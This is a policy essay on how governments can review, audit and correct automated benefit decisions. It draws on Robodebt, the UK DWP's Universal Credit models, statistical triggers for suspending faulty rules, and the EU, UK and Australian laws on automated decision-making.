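A reviewer must be able to accept new evidence, which South Africa's grant tribunal could not do, and to reject an unlawful rule, which the highest Dutch administrative court long refused to do. She must also be free to ignore the software's answer. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by algorithm would simply produce the same decision again. It would if the agency ran the same fixed rule on the same data. A human reviewer can also repeat the decision if she starts from the software's figure and looks for reasons to change it. It would be safer for her to read the claimant's evidence and reach her own answer before seeing the software's. This takes longer, so agencies might reserve it for appeals and large debts.

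The evidence on whether people overrule automated advice is mixed. The survey of 41 government oversight policies mentioned earlier found that human oversight often gave little real control. A 2020 field study by Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues was more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave some wrong risk scores to staff who screened reports of child neglect. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family, which an official who sees only the software's summary cannot do.

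The DWP tries to keep caseworkers from deferring to its Universal Credit advances model, which assesses requests for early payment and picks some for staff to check. According to the campaign group Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, caseworkers do not see the model's risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-risk cases. Without the mix, they could infer that the model had rated every case they received as high-risk.

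The low-risk cases take up staff time, but they also provide a comparison group. A minister said in 2025 that the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. That ratio alone doesn't show how many people are wrongly suspected. If 5 per cent of the control group had a problem, 15 per cent of those the model picked would have one, and the other 85 per cent would have done nothing wrong.

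*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported in April 2026 that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests after review, and that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years. To judge whether staff disagree with the model often enough, outsiders would also need to know how many requests it flagged and the results of any appeals. Hiding the score protects only the first decision, because a reviewer who hears an appeal sees that a colleague has already refused the request.

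### From one reversal to everyone affected

Suppose an agency introduces version 12 of its income rule, which counts holiday pay twice by mistake. In six months the agency uses it in 40,000 decisions, and 2,000 people get a debt that is too large. Only 1 per cent of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 18 of those 20 cases. Appeals have produced a corrected share of 0.9 per cent. The agency could reach the other 1,982 people, including the two who lost, by the following procedure:

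1. Store the rule version, the data and the result with every decision.
2. Record the reason for every reversal.
3. Check regularly whether appeals on any one ground succeed unusually often.
4. If they do, suspend the rule while staff investigate.
5. Publicly accept the reviewers' reasoning or appeal against it.
6. If the rule was wrong, recalculate every decision that used it.
7. Notify everyone whose result changes, and repay them without waiting for them to appeal.

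The first step is to keep the inputs, the software version and the relevant circumstances at the time of each decision, so that a reviewer can reconstruct it, as Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Contestable Black Boxes*. Such records would have made it unnecessary to search Robodebt files by hand for averaged debts. Storing so much personal information creates a privacy risk, so the agency needs strict limits on who can see it.

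Where possible, the tribunal should supply the reasons for reversal, because an agency could hide a pattern by labelling similar cases differently. The agency should also record the ground of each appeal that it settles or concedes. Otherwise it could keep a bad rule out of the statistics by paying everyone who appeals.

#### When to suspend a rule

Suppose reviewers normally reverse 30 per cent of appeals. They would then reverse about 6 of every 20. If each appeal had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least 18 successes would be:

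P(18 or more) = 190 × 0.3¹⁸ × 0.7² + 20 × 0.3¹⁹ × 0.7 + 0.3²⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

The three terms are the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 successes. There are 190 ways to choose which 18 of the 20 appeals succeed. The three chances add up to about 1 in 27 million, so chance is not a believable explanation.

An agency should act long before the evidence is this strong. The table assumes that the agency tracks 200 grounds of appeal and gets 20 appeals on each every quarter. A false alarm is an alarm caused by chance alone.

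| Successes out of 20 that set off the alarm | False alarms per quarter | Chance of an alarm if 60% of appeals succeed | Chance of an alarm if 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | About 1 | 60% | Over 99% |
| 14 | About 0.05 | 25% | Over 99% |
| 18 | Almost none | 0.4% | 68% |

With a threshold of 14, the agency would suspend a sound rule by chance about once every five years. It could set a lower threshold of 12 for staff to take a closer look. An alarm is only a reason to investigate, because an advice centre may have brought 20 unusually strong cases, or people may have won with evidence the agency could not have had.

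This trigger could have worked even with Robodebt's tiny appeal rate. At one tribunal case per 2,000 debts, the scheme's average of 183,000 debts a year would have led to 20 cases in about 80 days. Tribunal members went against averaging in 79 per cent of the decisions that dealt with it, which gives an 89 per cent chance of at least 14 successes. Allowing 21 weeks for internal review and the tribunal, the alarm would probably have gone off within eight months, after some 114,000 debts. The department raised 794,000. (The estimate assumes a steady flow of debts and that people appealed promptly.)

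#### What happens after the alarm

The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends regular reports on tribunal results, which would inform people who can act on them. Agencies would also set measurable targets for improvement. But Robodebt's managers ignored plenty of information. Suspension of a rule should therefore be automatic unless a named official publishes reasons for keeping it in use.

Suspending a sound rule delays valid debts, and suspending a rule that grants benefits could stop payments. In the holiday pay example, the agency would keep paying people and hold back only the new debts.

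The agency may also be right about the law, as the Australian department largely was in the apportionment dispute. It could have perhaps 28 days to accept the reviewers' reasoning or take the question to a court, and it would keep the affected debts on hold during an appeal. The Ombudsman suggests a test case programme with its own funding, like the one Australia's tax office has long had. Then a person who won a small debt case would not have to pay for a legal argument that matters mainly to other people. In Australia, the tribunal's president could also report a pattern that the agency had missed.

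Recalculation is easy only if the agency already holds the right data. For the holiday pay error, the software can quickly rerun all 40,000 cases. Correcting averaged debts is harder because the agency needs earnings records for each fortnight, and some employers will have destroyed theirs. The agency should cancel any part of a debt that it can't prove. Michigan did much the same when it dropped fraud findings for which it could not get weekly wage records.

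If the average mistake in the holiday pay example were $300, the agency would owe the remaining people about $595,000. An agency with a fixed budget may be reluctant to look for debts like this. Parliament could reduce that reluctance by paying for corrections from a separate fund, but managers would then bear less of the cost of a careless design.

### Checking decisions that nobody appeals

The feedback procedure works only if someone appeals. The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied disability benefits, argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. As Daw and colleagues summarise his argument, fairness and accuracy depend on how the whole system performs, so an agency has to monitor it continuously. Mashaw called this the "management side of due process".

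Random audits are the most direct way to do this, but the auditors need fresh evidence. If they only reread the file, they may repeat its errors, because averaged earnings, for example, can look consistent even if they misstate what the person earned.

An audit of 400 random decisions would estimate a 10 per cent error rate to within about 3 percentage points, but it is less good at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a sample of 400 has only about a one-in-three chance of including an example. The people affected may notice the fault sooner, so audits can't replace appeals.

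The US government already audits food assistance this way, checking random samples of household files for overpayments and underpayments. Daw and colleagues point out that these checks concentrate on payment errors and do not measure how many eligible people gave up before finishing an application. An auditor in Missouri could have found every payment correct while thousands of people were trying to get through on the phone. Audits should therefore also cover abandoned applications and refusals for missed interviews.

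Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray later studied how US agencies check the quality of decisions they make in large numbers. Ho and other colleagues had earlier examined a check that failed at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. For nearly 15 years, the board randomly selected 5 per cent of its draft decisions for review by staff lawyers, who told the judge about mistakes before the decision went out. Ho and his colleagues compared nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or won. The way the board measured accuracy had discouraged strict review, because reporting more errors would have made its results look worse.

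Auditors also need to be independent of the people whose work they check. In November 2026, DWP admitted that auditors who checked the quality of benefit assessment reports were on secondment from the private companies that supplied the reports, according to Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026). Seconded auditors have relevant experience, but their careers may depend on the companies they are supposed to criticise.

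Australian Public Law's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025) describes legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng's argument that agency managers must control automated systems themselves, alongside outside review. Internal checks can find a fault before the first letter goes out. In 2014, the Australian department's own analysis found that about 95 per cent of averaged debts were inaccurate, so even a random sample of 20 would have contained about 19 wrong ones, but the department went ahead anyway. An audit result should therefore be able to suspend a rule in the same way as a run of successful appeals.

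### Learned models and models that write text

A fixed rule is relatively easy to repair, because programmers can find the faulty line, change it and recalculate. A machine-learning model is harder to repair because it has no such line. It may combine hundreds of details in a way that nobody wrote down, and retraining it to remove one error can introduce others.

Aler Tubella and colleagues propose comparing each disputed decision with a written specification of what the law requires. For a benefit, one requirement might be that earnings count only in the fortnight when the person earned them. A reviewer could find that a decision broke this requirement without knowing how the model worked. The researchers illustrated the idea with airline ticket prices but had not tried it on a real system. They expect it to work best where the law is clear, so it would help less with a judgment such as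 whether someone is a "fit and proper person".

The specification can also be wrong. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that if a regulator has approved the specification, showing that the system complied with it could be enough to dismiss a complaint. If a Dutch specification had included the all-or-nothing rule, every parent who complained would then have lost. Reviewers must be able to reject the specification as well as the result.

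Someone may also have a good case even if the model is accurate overall. Huang and Grote write that if a model is right for 95 per cent of people, the person has to show that she is probably among the other 5 per cent. Suppose a fraud model has learned that people with several recent addresses often make false claims. A woman who has moved three times to escape a violent partner can explain why the pattern doesn't apply to her, but only if she knows that her addresses counted against her.

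Discrimination is harder for one person to uncover. A model might treat women fairly on average, and older people too, but treat older women badly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 combinations to test. That is too many for a claimant with a handful of queries, but an auditor with access to the model can test them all.

When reviewers keep reversing a learned model's decisions on similar grounds, the agency can withdraw that version and either return to an earlier one or have staff make the decisions. Before launching a replacement, the agency should test it on the reversed cases and on a random sample of others to check that the fix has not caused new errors. It can then rerun past cases through the replacement and have staff examine those whose results change.

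Agencies should keep more detailed records when they use models that generate text, because these models can give different answers to the same request. Suppose a model summarises claimants' files and sometimes leaves out payslips sent as photographs, and officials who read only the summaries refuse the claims. The agency should keep the exact summary, the instructions it gave the model and the original documents. Reviewers should read the originals.

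After several successful appeals, the agency finds 30,000 files with photographed payslips. It checks 300 at random and finds omissions in 24, or 8 per cent, which suggests that about 2,400 people are affected. The agency can't identify the others without checking the remaining files. At ten minutes per file, the full check would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff for a year. This is expensive, but the agency could use a second model to compare each summary with the documents and put the likely omissions first.

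Claimants also use language models, which Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A chatbot may help a wronged person write an appeal they would otherwise have abandoned. It also makes weak appeals easier to write, which can lower the reversal rate and lengthen the queue. An agency that still compares its reversal rate with an old 30 per cent baseline could then miss a faulty rule, so it should update the baseline regularly and track the number of reversals as well as the rate.

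### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorises the automation, as it often would for benefits, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards. An agency can't always escape the article by adding a nominal human step. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

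The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for benefits. It gives people affected by these decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered income averaging, even though a simple calculation can do as much damage as a learned model.

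Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances than before. Organisations must still tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

Australia's new disclosure rules, Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9, start on 10 December 2026. *Bringing transparency to invisible decisions* (Kind, 2026), by Australia's privacy commissioner, discusses them. If an organisation uses personal information in computer programs that make significant decisions, or do much of the work for them, its privacy policy must describe the kinds of data and decisions involved. A researcher or advice centre could learn from the policy that an agency automates decisions about debts, but the woman with the averaged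 debt would still not learn how the software had calculated hers.

Australia is discussing stronger rules for automated decisions. In 2023 the Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for these decisions, with a clear path to review. In July 2026 the government still listed such a framework among its plans (Carolino, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, 2026). In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. The bill would also generally ban automating discretionary judgments (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

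The European and British rights mainly help people who challenge their own decisions, and the Australian rules inform the public. None requires an agency to recalculate the cases of people who never appealed, so a government that wants the full feedback procedure would have to write that duty into law.

### Britain's test of AI for selecting reviews

In November 2026, DWP was testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These Targeted Case Reviews check whether people are getting the right amount. The test is a change from December 2024, when a minister told parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select these reviews, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records.

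In October 2026, DWP had also said, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation. But a person selected for review still has to prove that her claim is correct. The model selects claims for review based on risk, so she has nothing to appeal until an official changes or stops her payment.

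Staff had already completed 1,149,940 reviews and found 243,600 claims incorrect, or 21 per cent, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The share for 2024–25 was 20 per cent, lower than the department expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Better selection could spare many people an unnecessary check. But even if the model doubled the rate to 42 per cent, more than half of the people it selected would have correct claims.

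The 21 per cent comes from claims the department targeted because it considers them at risk, so it isn't the error rate for Universal Credit as a whole. A model that became better at finding errors would raise the figure even if claims overall became more accurate. By continuing to pick some claims for review at random, the department can measure the real error rate, find mistakes the model misses and get a fair baseline for judging the model's results.

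Bias is a particular concern because of the department's experience with the advances model. *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, reports that the older model had discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. A parliamentary committee found that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias. It has since published a fairness assessment in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which weighs the statistics against the risk of fraud and the delays to payments. But the department assessed its own system, and outsiders can't repeat the assessment without the data.

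There is also little research on how claimants experience the reviews. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the reviews and is based on 22 interviews. A sample this small can reveal problems with the process but can't show how common they are.

DWP could answer many of the open questions during the test. For claims picked by the model and for those picked at random, it could publish how many had errors, how many people lost money, how many asked for an internal review and how many won. It could break these figures down by age, disability and nationality. If people whose claims the model picked won their reviews much more often than the others, staff might be deferring to the model, and DWP could suspend the model before extending it to millions of claims.
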